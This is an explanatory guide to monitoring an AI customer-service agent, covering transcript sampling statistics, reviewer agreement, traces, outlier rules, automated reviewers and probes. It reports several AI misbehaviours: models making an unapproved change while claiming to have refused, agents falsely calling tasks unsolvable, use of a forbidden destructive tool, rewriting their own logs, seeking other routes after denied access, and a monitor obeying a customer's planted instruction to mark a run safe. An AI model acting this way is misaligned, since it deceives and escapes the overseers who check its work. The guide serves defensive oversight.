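A problem in the sample is also a reason to search the other runs. Once a reader has found one double refund, an engineer can write a query that finds every order with two identical refunds issued within an hour of each other, and run it on all 5,000 runs and on earlier months. The search can go back only as far as the retailer has kept logs. The payment-card standard requires companies to keep audit logs for at least 12 months, with the latest three months immediately available. If the query finds more double refunds, the retailer should run it every day as a permanent rule, so that readers no longer need to look for that error themselves.

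The retailer should also turn the failure into a test. Braintrust advises saving the original input, the expected behaviour and a description of what went wrong, then running the test whenever someone changes the agent. The retailer's test would use a fake payment tool that pays the refund but returns a timeout. The agent passes if it checks the ledger before trying again.

Harmless oddities recur too, and reviewers can save time by listing them. Chuvakin describes a security log in which message types 1 to 7 appear every day. When type 8 first appears, the analyst investigates and, if it is benign, can add it to the baseline of normal messages. The retailer's readers could keep a similar list, so that nobody investigates the same slow courier service every week. Each entry needs a date and a reason, because a change to the courier's system could make the old explanation wrong.

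### Open coding

The readers leave the category on the form blank at first because they describe failures in their own words before naming any categories, as they did for the retailer's first catalogue. Researchers call this open coding, where "coding" means labelling. It is usually the first stage of grounded theory, the method used to develop the MAST taxonomy of agent failures.

Suppose the readers bring these three notes to their weekly meeting:

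- "Paid the refund twice after a timeout."
- "Sent the same invoice again because the mail server was slow."
- "Booked a second courier when the first booking didn't load."

The notes all describe the same failure, in which the agent repeats an action without checking whether the first attempt worked. If the form had offered "refund error", "email error" and "delivery error", the readers would have put each note in a different category. Instead, they can turn the shared failure into a yes-or-no question for future transcripts, and an engineer can look for one fix that covers all three tools.

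Dubois and colleagues followed a similar process in their study of agents that refused cybersecurity exercises. After reading some of the low-scoring transcripts, they defined four categories: real attempt, partial refusal, indirect refusal and complete refusal. When they later checked their automated classifier, they found agents that gave up and claimed the exercise was unsolvable, so they rewrote the definition of indirect refusal to include this behavior.

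Open coding uses free descriptions, which take longer to write than a tick in a box and can't be counted until someone has sorted them. The retailer should keep the descriptions even after it has a stable list of categories, when it will be tempted to record only the category. The description should come first on the form, because a reader who starts from a list tends to look for what is on it.

### Comparing two readers

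Even with good categories, two people may judge the same transcript differently. The script gives ten of each day's 50 transcripts to both readers, who don't see each other's forms, so that the retailer can measure how often they disagree. Each reader gets 30 transcripts a day, and after five days the retailer has 50 that both have read. The table shows an invented result.

| | Reader B flags it | Reader B clears it | Total |
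|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A flags it | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Reader A clears it | 2 | 42 | 44 |
| Total | 6 | 44 | 50 |

Six flags in 50 is well above the agent's 1% rate of runs with serious problems because the readers also flag minor faults and two-fifths of the sample comes from risky groups.

The readers agree on 46 of the 50 transcripts, or 92%. This sounds impressive, but most transcripts are fine, so two people who cleared nearly everything without much thought would also agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, pₒ, with the agreement that chance alone would produce, pₑ:

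κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Each reader flags 6 of 50 transcripts, or 12%, and clears 88%. If they flagged transcripts at random at those rates, they would both flag 0.12 × 0.12 = 1.44% of them and both clear 0.88 × 0.88 = 77.44%. Chance agreement is therefore 78.88%, and

κ = (0.92 − 0.7888) / (1 − 0.7888) = 0.1312 / 0.2112 ≈ 0.62.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The two readers achieved about 62% of the possible agreement beyond chance.

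Correcting for chance agreement is especially useful for spotting a reader who has stopped reading. Suppose Reader B clears all 50 transcripts without opening them, while Reader A flags six. They agree on 44 transcripts, or 88%, which might look acceptable. But chance agreement is also 88%, because B clears everything and A clears 88%, so kappa is 0.

Kappa is unstable with so few flags. If Reader B had missed just one of the four transcripts that both readers flagged, kappa would have fallen from 0.62 to 0.49. The retailer should therefore track kappa over several weeks and not judge anyone on a single figure. Kappa also can't show who is right, because two readers who misunderstand the returns policy in the same way can agree perfectly and both be wrong.

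The four disagreements are more useful than the score. The readers should go through them together to find out whether one reader missed something or they interpreted a category differently. In the second case, the retailer has to fix the form. Dubois and colleagues suggest rewriting ambiguous categories or adding intermediate levels. For more than two raters, they recommend related measures such as Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha.

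### How the routine decays

A review can work well in its first month and be worthless by its sixth. In its 2016 guidance, the PCI Security Standards Council described organisations that decided the benefits of active monitoring didn't justify the cost and spent their resources elsewhere. Bartels (2018), in *PCI Requirement 10.6.1*, an article for the audit firm KirkpatrickPrice, described "log fatigue" in many recent breaches. Neither source measures how quickly reviews decline, but a daily review of mostly uneventful transcripts seems just as vulnerable to decline.

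The most visible failure is putting the review off for a day because a reader is ill or the sales season has begun. Weekends are the most common gap. The Council advises companies to check logs seven days a week, including holidays. If nobody at the retailer reads logs between Friday morning and Monday morning, an error on Friday afternoon can go unnoticed for almost three days. When the full sample isn't possible, one person could read ten random transcripts and note that the sample was short.

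Someone also has to notice when the review stops. Since 31 March 2025, the payment-card standard has required companies to detect failures of their log review mechanisms and respond promptly, as they would to a firewall failure. The retailer could have software count the completed forms at noon and alert a manager if any are missing.

The review can also decay in a way that is harder to see, when a reader who is short of time puts aside a forty-page warranty dispute and picks a simple delivery question instead. The sample then contains mostly easy runs, and the error rate appears to fall. The manager can prevent this by comparing the saved draw with the completed forms. Readers shouldn't replace a transcript, and if one won't open, they should report that as a finding.

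The worst forms are those that someone filled in without reading the transcript. Typing "nothing found" takes a few seconds, and after a hundred sound transcripts it will usually be correct. A manager can check the access log to see whether and when a reader opened each transcript. The manager can also occasionally include an old transcript with a known fault. Readers should be told about this in advance, and the manager should use the results to decide when they need a break or a smaller batch. If readers expect punishment for a missed fault, they may start flagging everything.

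Rotating readers helps with several of these problems. Two people who read together for months may get used to recurring faults that a new reader might question, such as the agent always requesting the order number twice. With six trained people, the retailer could replace one member of the pair each week, so that a newcomer always works with someone who knows the current categories. Rotation can also bring in different knowledge. Braintrust suggests that engineers examine tool calls while product managers and subject experts judge answer quality and policy compliance. At the retailer, an engineer would probably recognise a dangerous retry sooner, and someone from customer service would know that the returns period had changed. But new readers need training, and agreement may drop for a week or two after each change.

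### Customers' personal data

Human review also creates a privacy problem, because reviewers see what customers wrote. Transcripts contain names, addresses and photographs of people's kitchens. A customer may explain that she urgently needs a new fridge because she keeps insulin in it. She says this to get a delivery date, and may not expect an employee to read it the next morning.

Visa's 2004 standard allowed only people whose jobs required it to view audit logs. The current version keeps that rule and also requires a record of all access to the logs. At the retailer, this means only the readers on duty and the people who investigate their findings can open transcripts, and the system records every opening. The retailer can use this record to identify an employee who looks up a neighbour's order or a reader who clears transcripts without opening them.

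Software can remove much of the personal data from logs before anyone reads them, a step Dubois and colleagues include in preparing logs for analysis. However, if the software replaces every email address with the word "email", it will hide the kind of leak that the readers are looking for. In the run with the invoice, they would see the agent send a document to "email" but couldn't tell that the address had changed.

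The retailer can avoid this by giving each value its own label. The customer's original address becomes EMAIL-1 throughout the transcript, and the new one becomes EMAIL-2. A reader can then see that the agent replaced EMAIL-1 with EMAIL-2 and sent the invoice to EMAIL-2, without learning either address. If she needs the real values, such as to phone the customer, she can request them and give a reason, which the system saves.

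Card numbers need stricter treatment, because customers sometimes type them into a chat. Visa's 2004 standard required companies to make stored card numbers unreadable, including in logs. On screen, staff without a specific need for the full number could see at most the first six and last four digits. The retailer should remove card numbers before it saves the transcript, since no reader needs a full card number to judge a refund.

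The retailer should also tell customers that staff may read their conversations, and check what data-protection law requires wherever its customers live. Masking won't catch everything, and it would miss the remark about insulin unless someone had set it to look for health information. Readers should also be careful about what they write on the forms, because the retailer may keep the forms long after it has deleted the transcripts. A reader can describe the fault and give the run number without copying the customer's name or story.

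## What a sample of a given size can detect

Fifty transcripts a day is 1% of the retailer's runs. That is enough to find a common fault within days, but a rare one may continue for weeks before a reader opens a transcript that contains it.

### The chance of drawing a problem run

Let p be the base rate of some problem. A transcript drawn at random is free of it with probability 1 − p. If runs are independent of each other, n transcripts are all free of it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of drawing at least one problem run is

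P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose the agent repeats an action after a timeout in 0.1% of runs, or five a day, and nobody at the retailer knows about this fault yet. To keep the sums simple, suppose also that the readers draw all 50 of their transcripts at random, instead of only 30. Their chance of drawing at least one of the five faulty runs on a given day is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 4.9%.

Setting P to 95% and solving for n gives the number of transcripts they would need:

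n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

Readers also miss some of the problems in the logs they read. If they notice 70%, they find problems at a rate of 0.7p, which replaces p in both formulas.

| Base rate | Problem runs a day at the retailer | Chance that 50 transcripts include one | Transcripts for a 95% chance | The same, if readers notice 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 250 | 92% | 59 | 85 |
| 1% | 50 | 39% | 299 | 427 |
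| 0.1% | 5 | 4.9% | 2,995 | 4,279 |
| 0.01% | One every two days | 0.5% | 29,956 | 42,795 |

A problem that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as much reading to find. The total number of runs hardly matters, so a company with five million runs a day would also need about 300 transcripts to find a 1% problem. Fewer transcripts are needed when the sample covers a large part of the total. If five of a day's 5,000 runs had a problem, readers would need about 2,250 transcripts, rather than 2,995, for a 95% chance of catching at least one of the five.

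Rates near 1% occur in tests of agents. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026) tests agents on live tool servers. In 8,496 runs, the agent had access to a potentially destructive tool that it was not supposed to use, and it used the tool in 75 of them, or 0.9%. Someone who read 50 of the 8,496 transcripts at random would have had about a 36% chance of seeing at least one such use.

Vets have long used the same arithmetic to decide how many animals to test before declaring a herd or country free of a disease. *Changes in the risk management of Salmonella enterica subspecies diarizonae* describes a Swedish survey designed to detect, with 95% confidence, an infection present in 1% of sheep herds. With tests that would identify 95% of infected herds, the survey needed 315 herds. The researchers raised this to 474 because they expected many farmers not to respond. Transcripts that won't open similarly reduce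 the retailer's sample, so it should count only those that someone read.

*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis et al., 2026) applies the formula to agent transcripts. Ruling out a flaw that affects 5% or more of transcripts takes 59 clean transcripts if the reader misses nothing, about 75 if the reader catches 80% of flaws, and about 120 if the reader catches 50%. (The paper's figure of 99 transcripts for a 2.5% rate appears to be a slip, since the formula gives 119.) These numbers assume that someone checks every suspected flaw, so that no false findings remain. Measuring how often a flaw occurs takes more reading than detecting it. The paper recommends about 200 transcripts to estimate a rate of up to 10% to within five percentage points.

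A larger sample won't help if the transcripts give no sign of the problem. *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) ran nine models repeatedly through office tasks and compared the database before and after each run. One family of models made a change that required a committee's approval while claiming to have refused. Graders who relied on the transcript would have scored those runs as safe. The retailer's readers are partly protected against this because they also check the payment ledger.

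The retailer could raise the share of problems its readers notice by giving every transcript to both of them. If each notices 70% and their misses are independent, together they would notice 91%. But 25 transcripts read twice are then equivalent to about 23 read perfectly, while 50 read once are equivalent to 35, so reading more transcripts once is better for finding problems. Both readers open the same ten transcripts each day to measure how often they disagree, which leaves them time for fewer different transcripts.

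### What a clean sample rules out

At a rate of 0.1%, the repeated-action fault would affect five customers a day, but the readers' sample would contain no example of it on 95 days out of 100. A manager who sees a report of no faults therefore needs to know how high the rate could still be.

The usual way to work this out is to find the base rate at which a clean sample would occur only 5% of the time, which means solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. This gives np ≈ 3, or

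p ≈ 3/n

If n transcripts contain no problem, the upper 95% limit on the base rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. For published series in which no patient had died or lost a limb because of an injured blood vessel, the upper limit ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100, depending on the number of patients. The rule works well even for small samples. With 20 patients it gives 15%, and the exact limit is 14%.

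| Clean transcripts in a row | Time at 50 a day | Upper 95% limit | Problem runs a day this allows | The same, if readers notice 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 day | 6% | 300 | 429 |
| 350 | 1 week | 0.9% | 43 | 61 |
| 1,500 | 30 days | 0.2% | 10 | 14 |
| 3,000 | 60 days | 0.1% | 5 | 7 |

The longer periods are informative only if the agent stays the same. If the retailer switches to a new model on day 20, the previous 19 clean days are weak evidence of how the new model behaves, and the count should start again.

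A manager who sees one clean batch might misuse the limit by budgeting for 300 repeated refunds a day, although 300 is only the highest number that the sample leaves plausible. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistics paper, warns that such cautious limits can backfire when people use them in later predictions or decisions, and recommends combining the sample with existing knowledge. At the retailer, if 1,500 random transcripts from the previous month contained two repeated actions, the simplest approach is to add the 50 clean ones and estimate 2 in 1,550, or about 0.13%. This estimate also assumes that the agent hasn't changed.

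### Recurring faults and single events

If a fault recurs every day and the readers have a chance q of finding it each morning, the average wait is 1/q days. At 4.9%, that is about 20 days, during which the agent repeats an action in roughly 100 runs. If the readers notice only 70% of the faults in what they read, the daily chance falls to 3.4% and the average wait rises to about 29 days.

The wait varies widely around these averages. Perfect readers have an even chance of finding the fault within 14 days, but one time in 20 they take more than 60. With readers who notice 70%, one wait in 20 is longer than 85 days. These figures count review days, so 20 days would take four weeks for a team that works only from Monday to Friday.

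The readers get only one chance to catch an event that happens once. When the agent emailed a customer's address to a stranger on Monday, that run was one of 5,000. The readers opened 50 of those runs on Tuesday morning, so they had a 1% chance of seeing it. If they missed it, they would move on to Tuesday's runs on Wednesday, and nobody would have a reason to open the stored transcript.

If an event appears in only one run, the chance that a sample includes it equals the share of runs that reviewers read. For a 95% chance, they would have to read 4,750 of that day's 5,000 transcripts. Even if a dozen unrelated leaks occurred over a year, a 1% sample would have only about an 11% chance of including at least one.

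Prove AI, which builds tools for auditing AI systems, notes in an article on spot checks that when an unsampled item later proves wrong, the honest explanation is that the system worked as designed. Managers find this hard to say to someone who has suffered a loss, so they tend to promise a larger sample. If the retailer doubled its sample to 100 transcripts, the average time to find the repeated-action fault would fall from 20 days to about ten, and the chance of catching the leaked address would rise from 1% to 2%. For harm it can't accept even once, the retailer needs a check on every run, such as a supervisor's approval before the agent acts.

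Prove AI also observes that companies usually know their sample size, because it depends on how much their staff can read, but seldom write down the error rate they are willing to miss. The retailer could start from that rate. If it wants a 95% chance of finding any fault that affects 1% of runs within a week, it needs to read 299 transcripts a week with perfect readers, or 427 with readers who notice 70% of faults. Reading fifty a day gives 350 a week, which is enough for the perfect readers but not for the others.

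### Reading more of the risky runs

The retailer's daily procedure already reserves 20 of its 50 places for riskier groups. This is stratified sampling, and it can find some faults much sooner without any extra reading. In the Swedish sheep survey, which also used it, about 80% of the herds were small, but the researchers drew half their sample from the large ones because getting rid of salmonella costs much more in a large herd.

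Suppose that in 200 of the day's 5,000 runs, a tool error is followed by an action that affects the outside world, such as a payment or a courier booking. These runs contain four of the five repeated actions. The fifth happened without a tool error, because a customer's message arrived twice and the agent handled it both times. The readers take 30 transcripts from the group of 200 and 20 from the remaining 4,800.

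They miss all four problem runs in the risky group only if all four are among the 170 transcripts that they don't open. The chance of finding at least one is therefore

1 − (170/200 × 169/199 × 168/198 × 167/197) ≈ 48%

The average wait falls from 20 days to about two. If the readers notice only 70% of what they read, the daily chance of detection is about 36% and the average wait is just under three days. The 20 transcripts from the other 4,800 runs add less than half a percentage point to the daily chance.

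This gain depends on choosing the right group. The table shows how the same 50 readings would do if the retailer had chosen the wrong one, assuming that the readers notice everything.

| Sample | Where the five problem runs are | Daily chance of finding one | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 at random | Anywhere | 4.9% | 20 days |
| 30 risky, 20 other | Four in the risky group | 48% | 2 days |
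| 30 risky, 20 other | One in the risky group | 16% | 6 days |
| 30 risky, 20 other | None in the risky group | 2.1% | 48 days |

Stratified sampling beats random sampling even if only one of the five problems is in the risky group, because that group then contains 20% of the problems but only 4% of the runs. If it contained exactly 4% of the problems, the readers would find as many on average as with a random sample, and if it contained less, they would find fewer. If the group contains none, the readers spend most of the morning on runs where the fault never occurs and take more than twice as long to find it.

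The retailer can't know in advance how good its grouping is, because it is looking for faults nobody has discovered. That is a good reason to keep 30 of the 50 places for the random draw, as its daily procedure does, even though a smaller random draw would find the expected faults sooner. The retailer also needs to check the groups regularly. Prove AI warns that an average coverage figure can hide groups that get very little review. If the number of warranty claims rises by 30% and the readers open the same number as before, their coverage of those claims falls by almost a quarter, while coverage across all runs may barely change.

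### Weighting the sample back to an overall rate

The random draw alone gives an overall error rate, but the retailer can also use the transcripts from the risky groups if it knows how likely each one was to be chosen. It counts each problem transcript as 1 divided by that probability, a method called inverse-probability weighting. Mohl and colleagues used this method after deliberately checking more of the transcripts that their software had flagged.

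In the example, a risky run has a 30 in 200 chance of selection, so each problem found there stands for about 6.7 runs. Each of the other transcripts has a 20 in 4,800 chance and stands for 240 runs. After 20 days, the readers have opened 600 risky transcripts and 400 others, out of 100,000 runs. Say they have found 12 repeated actions, all in the risky group. The estimate is

12 × 200/30 = 80 problem runs, or 0.08%

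The true figure is 100 runs, or 0.1%. Without weighting, the retailer would have divided 12 by 1,000 and reported 1.2%, which is 12 times too high.

However, one transcript can change the weighted estimate a great deal. If the readers had found one more problem, among the 400 other transcripts, it would have added 240 runs and quadrupled the estimate to 0.32%. Finding none there is also only weak evidence that problems are rare in that group. By the rule of three, 400 clean transcripts are consistent with a rate of up to 0.75%, or 36 problem runs a day among the 4,800, far more than the four a day in the risky group. The retailer should publish each group's estimate with its upper limit, so that a low overall figure doesn't hide how few transcripts anyone read from the larger group.

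The weights are correct only if each run belongs to one group. A run with a $300 refund after a tool error fits two of the groups in the retailer's daily procedure, so it has two chances of being selected. The script should assign each run to a single group before it draws the sample. It should also save the size of every group each day, because the weights can't be calculated without those sizes.

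### Many runs with the same cause

The detection formula treats runs as independent, but an agent's errors often have a common cause. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) describes a system that extracted information from business documents and failed on every document that wasn't an invoice, because it applied an invoice format to all of them. Prove AI gives the example of a company that samples 200 of 40,000 invoices and finds three errors. The estimated error rate is 1.5%, but if all three errors came from one supplier's layout, the agent might get almost every invoice with that layout wrong and almost all the others right.

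Suppose the retailer has a separate prompt template, a set of fixed instructions, for each type of task. A wrong line in the template for dishwasher claims makes the agent reject all 50 valid claims that day. A random sample of 50 transcripts has a 39% chance of including at least one of them, the same as if the 50 errors were unrelated. But because these errors share a cause, an engineer can trace one transcript to the template and find the other 49, whereas finding one of 50 unrelated errors would lead only to that error being corrected.

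Prove AI argues that a larger random sample is a poor way to find a cluster of errors and that a targeted review finds it immediately, which is true once someone knows where to look. Before that, a larger sample helps, and so does spreading the sample across templates. If the retailer has 40 templates and the readers open one transcript from each, their sample is certain to include a failure from any template that fails every time.

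Many faults are less consistent. Khurdi ran each task at least eight times per model and found no combination of model and task that caused damage on every run. In the 13 damaging combinations from the development stage, a single run would have missed the damage 80% of the time on average. A later test gave 57.5%, but it had only five such combinations. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the study, caused damage on one task, in 5 of 32 runs. At that rate, a reader would need 18 transcripts of the task for a 95% chance of seeing the damage, so one clean dishwasher claim is little reason to trust the template.

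Similar transcripts also add less information about the overall rate. Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is 0 if runs of the same task are no more alike than any others and 1 if they always have the same outcome. When readers open m transcripts of each type, n transcripts are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Khurdi measured a ρ for damage of 0.212 in one pool of results and 0.124 in another. If the retailer's readers saved time by picking ten templates and reading five transcripts of each, their 50 transcripts would be worth between 27 and 33. The test tasks differ from a shop's, so these values are only a guide. A random draw from the whole day avoids most of this loss.

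Errors can also cluster in time. If the repeated actions all happen on one day a month, when the payment provider updates its software, and affect 150 runs, the readers have about a 78% chance of drawing at least one of those runs. This is almost the same as their chance over a month in which the fault affects five runs a day. But if they miss the steady fault in the first month, they will probably find it in the second, whereas if they miss the single bad day, they have to wait for the next update. If the failure happened only once, they may never find it.

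### The delay built into a daily review

Even when the sample includes a transcript with a problem, there is a delay before anyone reads it. The retailer's script lists the runs from one calendar day, and reading starts at 9 a.m. the next day. The delay before reading starts ranges from 33 hours for an event just after midnight on Monday to nine hours for one at the very end of that day. If runs are spread evenly over the day, the average is 21 hours. Each reader then needs two and a half hours to read 30 transcripts at five minutes each, so a problem in the last transcript isn't found until at least 11:30.

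The retailer can shorten this delay without reading more transcripts. If the script covered the 24 hours up to 8 a.m. instead of the calendar day, the average wait before reading starts would fall from 21 hours to 13. Readers could also notice a wrong payment sooner by checking the outward actions of the whole batch before reading any transcript in full.

These changes matter most for common faults. If a fault affects 5% of runs, the readers will usually find an example in their sample on the first morning, so most of the delay comes from the timetable, and each day saved spares about 250 customers. For a fault that affects 0.1% of runs, the average wait is 20 days, so saving eight hours makes little difference.

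With the leaked address, a few hours could matter a great deal, but only if the readers are lucky enough to draw the transcript.

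## How automated monitoring turns logs into alerts

Software can process all 5,000 runs, so catching a problem doesn't depend on which runs are sampled. It can also start while the agent is still working. To turn a log into an alert, the retailer has to record each run in a consistent form, store the record, score it, compare the score with a threshold and send any run that scores above the threshold to someone who can act.

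### Recording and storing a run

Run 3117, in which the agent refunded one cracked kettle twice after a timeout, is a simple case to follow through these steps.

The code that records an agent's work as it happens is called instrumentation. Many companies build it on OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. OpenTelemetry records each operation as a span, with a start time, a duration and a set of named fields. The spans of one run form a trace. Its naming conventions for generative AI use `invoke_agent` for the agent's work as a whole, `chat` for a call to the model and `execute_tool` for a tool call. An invented trace of run 3117 might look like this:

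| Span | Start | Duration | Recorded fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| `invoke_agent` | 14:20:05 | 47 s | Agent name, conversation number |
| `chat` | 14:20:05 | 4 s | Model name, tokens in and out |
| `execute_tool` (look up order) | 14:20:09 | 1 s | No error |
| `chat` | 14:20:10 | 3 s | Model name, tokens in and out |
| `execute_tool` (refund) | 14:20:13 | 30 s | Error: timeout |
| `chat` | 14:20:43 | 3 s | Model name, tokens in and out |
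| `execute_tool` (refund) | 14:20:46 | 2 s | No error |
| `chat` | 14:20:48 | 4 s | Model name, tokens in and out |

These fields aren't enough to show that anything went wrong. The conventions make it optional to record the text of prompts and replies, along with the arguments and results of tool calls. This content can be very long and often contains personal data. Without it, the trace shows two refund calls but not that both were for $45 on the same order. The retailer has to turn this recording on and then mask personal data, as it does for its human readers.

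Field names can also change. In 2025, the conventions' name for the field that records the model's supplier changed from `gen_ai.system` to `gen_ai.provider.name`. Once the instrumentation uses the new name, a rule that searches for the old one finds nothing and gives no error, so the retailer should test its rules whenever it updates the instrumentation.

Storage settings can also undermine a monitor. Engineers who run websites often keep only a small share of traces, because page views are much alike. If the retailer kept one trace in ten, its monitor could never score the other nine. The retailer should keep every trace, or at least wait until each run ends before deciding whether to keep its trace, so that it never discards a run with a payment or an error.

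An agent that can write to the log store could also change the record of what it did. Chetan Arora, a software researcher at Monash University, lists this among the behaviours that current monitors are likely to miss, in The Indian Express' *When AI agents slip the leash*. OpenAI's September 2026 training guidelines recommend tamper-proof storage such as write-once accounts, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. These accounts accept new records but don't allow changes to old ones. The retailer would need to set an expiry date for the records, since it can't keep customers' conversations forever.

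Observability platforms store traces and provide tools for analyzing them. An engineer can open run 3117 as a timeline and notice the 30-second wait between the two refunds. Dashboards plot totals such as cost, errors and refunds per hour. Online evaluation scores real runs soon after they happen, while offline evaluation scores runs on a fixed set of test tasks.

Langfuse is an open-source platform that a retailer can host on its own servers, which may suit one that doesn't want to send transcripts to another vendor. It can run an automated reviewer on a chosen share of new traces. LangSmith, made by LangChain, can also score live runs, and it sends alerts when error rates, response times or evaluation scores cross a limit. Datadog, which began as a server monitoring tool, can show an agent's traces beside records from the other systems it affects. All three accept OpenTelemetry data, so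 the retailer can change platforms without rewriting all its instrumentation. The retailer still has to specify what it forbids, because none of the platforms comes with those rules.

### Fixed rules

The cheapest way to score a run is to check it against fixed rules. If the engineer's rule against two identical refunds within an hour had already existed, it would have flagged run 3117 at 14:20:48, when the second payment went through. The rule would also flag legitimate refunds to a customer whose two kettles both arrived cracked, so someone still has to check the order.

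Rules are fast, and anyone can find out why one fired. But they catch only what their author anticipated, which is why Dubois and colleagues found so few cases when they searched for refusals by keyword. The retailer would have the same problem if it searched closing messages for "sorry" to find customers the agent had turned away. It would find hundreds of apologies for late deliveries and miss a refusal that read "this falls outside our returns period".

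Rules work better on actions than on wording. Arora suggests treating an agent's attempt to find another way in after being denied access as a red flag. Software can find every case where the agent gets a permission error and then makes a different call for the same order, though a person still has to judge what the agent did next. Arora told The Indian Express that a monitoring system "can only be as good as the boundary it checks against". If the retailer has never decided whether the agent may split a refund into several payments, engineers can't write a reliable rule about it.

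### Statistical outliers

Statistical methods flag runs that differ greatly from others of the same type, so nobody has to set a limit for each type of task by hand. Suppose ten warranty disputes took 15, 16, 16, 18, 20, 20, 24, 24, 25 and 80 tool calls. A cut-off of three standard deviations from the mean would miss the run with 80 calls, because that run raises the mean to 25.8 and the standard deviation to 19.4, which puts it only 2.8 standard deviations above the mean.

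The median is much less sensitive to extreme values. Here it is 20. The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median of the distances from that value, here 4. A common outlier score for a run with x calls is

M = 0.6745 × (x − median) / MAD

The factor 0.6745 puts the score on roughly the same scale as standard deviations when the data follow a bell curve. For the run with 80 calls,

M = 0.6745 × (80 − 20) / 4 ≈ 10.1

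The usual cut-off is 3.5, which a warranty dispute with this median and MAD would exceed at 41 calls.

However, this score can't flag a warranty dispute for being too short. Even a run with a single call scores −3.2, which is within the cut-off, although approving a claim after one step is suspicious. The retailer could instead apply the formula to the logarithm of the number of calls. The MAD of the logarithms is about 0.2, so a run with 80 calls scores about 4.7 and a run with one call about −10, and both would be flagged.

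The formula also fails when more than half the runs have the same value. For example, if most delivery questions take exactly three calls, the MAD is zero and the score is undefined. A fixed rule is better in these cases.

### Sequences of tool calls

Two runs with the same number of calls can be very different, so the order of the calls matters too. A simple sequence model counts how often each tool follows each other tool and turns the counts into probabilities. The surprise of a transition from tool a to tool b is

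S = −ln P(b | a)

where P(b | a) is the probability that the agent's next call is b if its last call was a.

Suppose the agent has 20 tools and the logs contain 980 cases in which it made another call after a refund. In 399 of them, the next call sent a confirmation, and in none did it delete the customer's account. With raw counts, the deletion would have a probability of zero and infinite surprise, so the engineer adds one to the count for each tool. The confirmation then has a probability of 400 in 1,000, or 0.4, and a surprise of 0.9. The deletion has a probability of 1 in 1,000, or 0.001, and a surprise of 6.9.

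Adding up the surprise over a run makes long runs look unusual just because they are long, while averaging it can hide a single strange step. For example, a run of 20 calls with 18 ordinary transitions at 0.9 and one at 6.9 has an average of only about 1.2. The retailer should therefore also record the highest surprise in each run.

This model would probably miss the leaked address, because each step in that run often follows the one before it. A model that uses the last three calls could flag the sequence from the email change to the invoice as rare, but it needs far more data. With 20 tools, there are 400 possible pairs of calls and 160,000 possible sequences of four, most of which would never appear in the retailer's logs.

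### Clusters of transcripts

Clustering groups transcripts by topic. An embedding model turns each transcript into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A clustering program then groups similar lists, and a language model can write a short description of each group.

For example, the surge in false claims for cracked kettles would show up as a cluster that tripled in size. A new cluster of ten transcripts about a discount code that the retailer never issued would also be worth reviewing.

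Clusters tend to group transcripts by topic rather than by error, so a refund for the wrong kettle may appear beside a refund for the correct one. One way to address this is to train a classifier on the embeddings. OpenAI's LASER (Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively) combines simple classifiers like this with reasoning models to select the data most worth evaluating. The retailer could similarly have an automated reviewer judge a few hundred transcripts, train a classifier on its judgments, and use the classifier to choose which transcripts the reviewer should read next.

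### Automated reviewers

An automated reviewer costs more because a language model has to process the whole transcript. Its prompt contains the retailer's policy, the transcript, and a list of yes-or-no questions, with instructions to cite the line numbers that support each answer. For the run with the leaked address, a useful question would be "Did the agent send personal details to an address that changed earlier in the same run?" The reviewer should answer yes and cite lines 5 and 9. A person can then check those lines without reading the rest.

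The retailer should prompt the monitor to give its evidence before its verdict, and to answer "unclear" when the transcript doesn't contain enough evidence to decide. The prompt also has to make clear that the transcript is material to judge, not instructions to follow. Otherwise the monitor might obey a customer who writes that any reviewer should mark the run as safe.

How many cases a monitor catches depends on both its model and the wording of its prompt. According to the Spanish-language technology site Diario TI, OpenAI found that monitors built on its GPT-5.6 Sol model caught significantly more cases than monitors built on GPT-5.6 Terra or GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI acknowledged that part of the difference arose because it had optimised the prompt for Sol. A company that moves its monitor to a different model should therefore adjust the prompt before it compares the two models.

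### Probes inside the model

All the methods so far use records of what the agent read, wrote and did. A probe instead uses the model's activations, the numbers that the model computes internally as it produces each token. If h is the list of activations at one token, a simple probe computes

s = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The term w·h means that the probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The score s lies between 0 and 1. Engineers choose w and b by collecting activations from examples that people or models have already labelled, and finding the values that best separate the bad examples from the good ones.

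A probe adds very little computation, because the model has already produced the activations. But a retailer that rents a closed model doesn't receive its activations, so only the developer can run probes on it. A company that hosts an open-weight model could train its own probes if it had enough labelled examples.

Because probes take little compute and automated reviewers are more thorough, developers often use them together. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, a digest of research papers, describes systems from Anthropic and Google DeepMind in which probes screen the traffic and a language model checks what they flag. Anthropic's probes use all of the model's layers and assess each request together with its answer, while Google DeepMind's use one middle layer and assess only the request. Both systems are designed to detect people who misuse a model, for instance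 to develop weapons or attack computers, rather than a model that acts against its instructions.

### Thresholds, alerts and response

The monitor raises an alert when a run's score crosses a threshold. If the retailer's staff can check 40 alerts a day, the monitor can flag at most 0.8% of the 5,000 daily runs. For a single scoring method, the engineer can look up the score that 0.8% of last month's runs exceeded and use it as the threshold. She should then leave it fixed for a while. If she recalculated it every day from that day's runs, the monitor would raise about 40 alerts a day regardless of how many runs had gone wrong.

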